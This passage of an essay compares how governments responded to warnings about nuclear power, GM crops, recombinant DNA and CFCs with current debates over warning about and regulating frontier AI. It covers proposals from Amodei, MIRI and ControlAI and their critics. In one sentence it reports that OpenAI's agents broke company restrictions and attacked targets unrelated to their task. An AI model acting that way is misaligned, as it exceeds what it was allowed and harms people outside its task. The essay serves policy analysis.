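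Wording predicts how much a restriction covers, but not whether a government will impose one. Legislators who want a broad ban also choose broad definitions, so the definition is often a result of that aim and not a separate cause of the ban's breadth. The effect of wording is unusually clear in the gene-editing case because legislators wrote the definition in 2001, before most of the techniques existed.

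### Too few cases and too many famous ones

Eight yes-or-no predictors can combine in 256 ways. Fifteen cases can cover at most 6 per cent of those combinations, so many different theories would fit the table equally well. A predictor no better than a coin toss would match at least 11 of the 15 outcomes by luck about 6 per cent of the time. With eight such predictors, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 per cent. The absence of a visible benefit matches 11 outcomes, so this match alone is weak evidence.

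Kolb's correlations have the same problem. A common correction for testing eight predictors requires a *p*-value below about 0.006 (0.05 divided by 8) instead of 0.05. In the full sample, party conflict, public opinion and whether a country already had reactors meet this threshold. In the group of 14, none of the seven remaining predictors, including openness, meets the equivalent threshold.

The cases also influenced one another. Zambian leaders could point to Europe when they refused GM maize, and Fukushima affected several countries at once, so the fifteen decisions provide less information than fifteen independent experiments would. The scores can also change with the date. A table from 2005 would have listed Sweden and Belgium as phasing out nuclear power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, both have since reversed course, as has South Korea, and Spain's phase-out is arguably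 the last still under way.

Famous cases can also mislead, because people remember bans better than warnings that led nowhere. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared American and European rules on food, chemicals, air pollution and consumer safety. He argues that the United States was usually stricter until about 1990 and that Europe then became stricter on many new risks. Vogel attributes this reversal to public pressure, the preferences of the officials in power, and the standards of evidence they apply. A fixed difference in national culture can't account for it. The effect of European food scandals in the 1990s fits Vogel's explanation.

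James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues had tested that reversal in 2005 on 100 risks picked at random from their list of almost 3,000. They compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. The most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter. Vogel may still be right about the prominent disputes, but they are a poor guide to regulation as a whole. A similar study of warnings from developers would be the best way to test the weak claim, but nobody has done one.

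### How well the comparison fits AI

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history can teach much about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and summarised the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, experts disagree more about its risks, and it is changing quickly and unpredictably. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds the common objection that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to show everyone the danger.

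Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful. If a nuclear policy worked only because governments could count and guard a rare material, policymakers learn what they would need before copying it. Röhrlich, a historian, thinks critics also oversimplify the nuclear past. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and governments had to negotiate it. Yet people say these uses are easy to separate for nuclear technology but not for AI.

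The comparison with genetic engineering is also imperfect, because one American agency paid for much of the early work on recombinant DNA and could make its rules a condition of funding, while private companies pay for most advanced AI. Vermeer suggests that nuclear controls are a better model if dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that governments can monitor, and that genetic engineering is closer if dangerous AI is widely accessible.

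Most of these objections concern proposals to copy a treaty or an inspection agency. Comparing how governments respond to warnings requires less similarity between the technologies, because legislators can face frightened voters, distrusted officials and industry lobbying over any of them. But the results about political systems may not apply well to AI. A reactor takes years to build in one place and needs many permits, so opponents get repeated chances to stop it. A company can release an AI model worldwide in a day, and in most places no local council or minister can stop it by withholding a permit.

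## What the record implies for warnings about AI

People who think advanced AI is dangerous have to decide how to warn about it and whether to ask for a particular law. Some people advise them to tone the warnings down, and others think it is dishonest to ask for anything less than a ban. Both sides make assumptions about how the public and legislators react. The earlier cases can therefore test their advice, although fifteen decisions can't prove any of it right.

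### Warnings as a cause of bad laws

ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, answered the 2023 statement on extinction with David Moschella's article *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*. Moschella argued that fears about AI shrink when people consider them one at a time. He wanted governments to start with existing laws on finance, health care and privacy, and to add rules later, when they knew where the problems were.

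Marc Hyden made a similar case after the warnings of September 2026. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, he wrote that companies should regulate themselves and that the Sanders and Casar bill would kill the American industry while Chinese competitors continued. Andrew Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he criticizes groups that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better.

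Kenya is the best historical support for this position, because one weak study was enough for the cabinet to override its own system of case-by-case assessment. But Séralini, who led the study, was not a developer, and none of the six broad restrictions in the comparison followed a developer's warning.

Hyden's preference for self-regulation has some support too, because biologists everywhere observed the voluntary pause of 1974. But they gave up only two types of experiment for a few months, and no major AI company paused when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023.

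On this view, a speaker should describe a documented problem, name the law that already covers it, and avoid mentioning extinction. But events may contradict this reassuring message. Moschella wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI systems turning against humans "remains the stuff of science fiction". Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke the company's restrictions and attacked targets unrelated to their task. The attacks were far from a takeover, but they make Moschella's assurance look careless.

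### Attaching a rule to the warning

Dario Amodei wants to warn people without exaggerating. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he complained that earlier "doomerism" had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a law modelled on the certification of aircraft. An outside tester would check every model above a certain amount of computing for four risks:

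- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for one of those four reasons. The law would also include protections against political favouritism. Such a law does well on the first three tests of overbreadth because it specifies the dangers, exempts smaller models and sets out how a company can get permission.

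The recombinant DNA case supports this approach. The biologists named two types of experiment and asked for a committee and a meeting. Detailed rules followed within two years. Amodei is in a weaker position than they were. The NIH could attach its rules to research grants, while he needs Congress to pass a law, and his company competes with the others the law would restrict.

The case of GM crops in Europe is evidence against relying on a ready-made rule. The EU had a procedure for assessing each crop, but ministers stopped using it because so few people trusted the officials who ran it. Someone who warns about AI and proposes a test therefore also needs to propose a tester whom people will trust.

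Specific rules can also go out of date. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly seen this in its own safety policies. He says minor items on a fixed list of requirements can end up taking 95 per cent of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than Congress can amend a law. The NIH dealt with the problem of outdated rules by reviewing its guidelines every year.

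A remedy may also look too small for the danger. In September, Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic called this a small first step, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. A legislator who compares Amodei's warning with the 14-day wait may reasonably decide that Anthropic isn't sincere about one or the other.

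### Asking for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has given up on milder requests and aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). It expects ordinary politics to reduce weaker proposals to "ineffective compromises", and thinks legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone. As a lesser step, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls they would need to halt dangerous development later.

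ControlAI also wants a prohibition, but a narrower one. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose an American ban on new data centres because companies could build abroad or use their existing ones more efficiently. They note that training a model like GPT-2 now costs about $73, whereas the original may have cost about $43,000. They would ban superintelligence through a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop alone. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should be able to agree on this because none gains from a technology that nobody can control.

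These proposals would still allow much of today's AI. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe systems.

Mirror life is the closest parallel to superintelligence, because its first successful experiment might be impossible to undo. People who disagree about banning superintelligence often disagree about whether AI carries the same risk. Amodei believes researchers can learn how to make stronger models safe by studying today's, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Lifland doubts that a year or two of such study would be enough. If Amodei is right, AI resembles recombinant DNA research, where biologists learned from the safer experiments.

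The Montreal Protocol counts against MIRI's pessimism about compromise. Its first cuts were too weak, but governments tightened them through regular reviews until the phase-out was nearly complete. They had time to do this because the ozone layer was thinning gradually. MIRI could reply that a superintelligent system would leave no time for a second attempt.

Judging by California's nuclear law, supporters of MIRI's proposed halt to AI development should expect it to be very hard to lift. MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge and "justified confidence" have changed drastically. There would be no deadline for reaching that confidence, and people could argue indefinitely about whether they had reached it. MIRI might not mind, since it thinks a halt may have to last decades.

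Plain speaking has won some political support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed the group's statement by May 2026, after less than a year and a half of mostly unsolicited approaches. The statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so the signatures don't show support for a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. He proposed it more than two years after MIRI published its strategy but soon after the summer's incidents, which probably did more to persuade him.

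### Company warnings and company interests

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

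Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, returned to the subject after Amodei's September essay. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, already disciplined them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), reported from a Bloomberg interview that he still liked the idea of transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent.

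Critics who want more regulation also distrust the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes for AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated decisions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, which politicians were discussing when the 2023 warnings appeared. He contrasts them with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the evidence of harm, and the nuclear industry, which played down its dangers.

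In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf is especially doubtful about outside evaluators with desks inside the company. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them to apply for jobs there eventually. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

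The claim that companies invented the fear is wrong. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The distraction theory also has little support. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for it in their experiments, and the EU added duties for the most capable general-purpose models to its AI Act during the period when, according to Kayser-Bril, the distraction was under way.

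None of this answers Karpf, because someone can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits their company. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. A company's interest is therefore a reason to examine its proposal closely, but the proposal may still be good.

Nuclear power shows a weakness in Sacks's alternative. The cover available to reactor owners under the Price-Anderson Act equalled only 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Liability works well for ordinary harm, but it can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

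Someone who shares these suspicions would advise a company to publish its evidence, ask for rules that others enforce and seek no favours in return. Anyone else warning about AI can cite researchers with no stake in the industry. Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) adds that new rules should not entrench the largest companies or harm open-source models.

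### One warning written three ways

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into the computers that run a water plant. It could announce this in three ways, using invented figures:

- *Danger only.* "Our new model can help people attack water and power systems. The consequences could be catastrophic."
- *Danger with a rule.* "Our new model took over a simulated water plant in 30 of 100 attempts. The law should make an outside laboratory run this test on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No company should release a model that succeeds more than 10 times in 100 until better safeguards bring it below that limit. Regulators should review the limit every year."
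- *Danger with a ban.* "Our new model can help people attack water and power systems, and we know of no safeguard that reliably prevents this. Governments should forbid anyone to build a model with this ability."

The danger-only version would probably make people slightly more worried, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Legislators' response is much harder to predict. After the 2023 extinction statement, which also named no remedy, Congress passed no law to restrict frontier AI. But a vague warning leaves the choice of remedy to whoever reacts first, and if an attack on a real water plant followed, officials could cite the warning to support almost any restriction.

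The version with a rule has the best evidence, because the AI Policy Institute's poll found far more support for safety standards than for a ban. The history of recombinant DNA shows that a legislature or agency may use such a proposal, although it is only one case. The outside laboratory matters because most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but support independent standards. The precaution might make some people more anxious, as in Innsbruck. People may also leave out the rule when they repeat the message, as in September, when headlines reduced Amodei's plan for slower progress to "brakes".

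The number of attempts in a test also affects how reliably it catches dangerous models. If a laboratory ran only 10 attempts and allowed one success, a model that would succeed in 20 per cent of attempts, twice the limit, would pass about 38 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts and 10 successes allowed, the same model would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. A company that asks for "safety testing" without saying how much could end up with a rule that misses many dangerous models.

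The version with a ban would probably win less support than the one with a rule if people could choose. A ban also suits this danger poorly, because a water company could use the same ability to find and repair its own weaknesses. The British bill has that problem. A ban would make more sense if no safeguard worked and governments could stop criminals from getting a similar model elsewhere. A developer that asks for a ban on its own product might be unusually persuasive, but there is no good evidence on this.

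One can be fairly confident about the small rise in worry, and moderately confident that more people would support the rule than the ban. Any prediction about the resulting law is little better than an informed guess. An experiment could make the first two predictions more reliable. Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in support for a particular bill. Testing all three versions with two speakers, such as a company executive and an academic, would take about 9,600 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

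### Honesty and emphasis

A company that feared a ban could also write a fourth version, saying that its model had "some cybersecurity skills" and omitting the 30 successful attacks. That would be deception even if the company was right that a ban would be a mistake, because legislators would be deciding based on false information.

Keeping quiet about AI's risks could backfire, as the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about its accident estimates did. Even sincere reassurance can backfire, as British officials learned from mad cow disease. These cases show that reassurance can reduce the trust a regulator will need for a targeted rule, though they don't prove that candour would have prevented later restrictions.

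Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He considers it his duty to be open about the risks and sees the resulting public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should". MIRI has stricter rules. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, its staff try to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, and they won't demand a halt merely as a bargaining tactic to get milder regulation.

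The same principle rules out exaggeration. In the comments on that article, one reader argued that "if we build it we all die" expresses more certainty than experts collectively have, and that admitting the uncertainty would be more credible and still alarming. Another commenter, who works at MIRI but was speaking personally, replied that MIRI presents its own view and has never claimed to speak for all experts. That defence is fair if listeners know whose view they are hearing.

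One could reasonably reply that everyone has to choose what to emphasise. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute that focuses on AI's present harms. They argue that each way of describing AI makes some policies seem natural and others hardly worth considering. They studied only one text from each and did not measure any effect on legislators, but the basic point is hard to dispute, because a speaker with two minutes has to leave most things out.

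Emphasis becomes deceptive when listeners would feel misled if they learned what was left out. A campaigner can honestly begin with lost jobs or escaped agents, as Engagious recommends, if those are real concerns and the campaigner doesn't hide a belief that extinction is likely. The use of a poll released with the 2025 statement on superintelligence shows how emphasis can go too far. The poll found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the current, unregulated pace of development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got that number by subtracting 5 from 100, he counted undecided respondents as opponents.

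Speakers can also mislead people about remedies. MIRI says that many people at other organisations privately share its views but give the public a "watered-down version". Someone who believes that only a ban would work, but asks for testing because it is more popular, gives legislators a false idea of the danger. Speakers avoid this by saying openly that testing is only a first step, as Amodei did in June when he wrote that stricter measures might become necessary.

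### When warnings lead to no rule

So far with AI, governments have more often failed by doing nothing binding than by imposing overbroad bans, and people who worry about such bans can overlook this. After the September warnings, President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the R Street Institute. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Three months later, Congress had still passed none of the bills its members had proposed.

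Earlier warnings also often took years to produce action. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer throughout. Someone who softens a warning to avoid a ban may therefore lengthen the delay, which is a more likely failure than a ban.

Doing nothing can also lead to an abrupt restriction later, such as the export controls of June 2026. American agencies could respond narrowly to StarLink maize because they already had rules for GM crops, but the administration had no comparable rules for an unsafe AI model.
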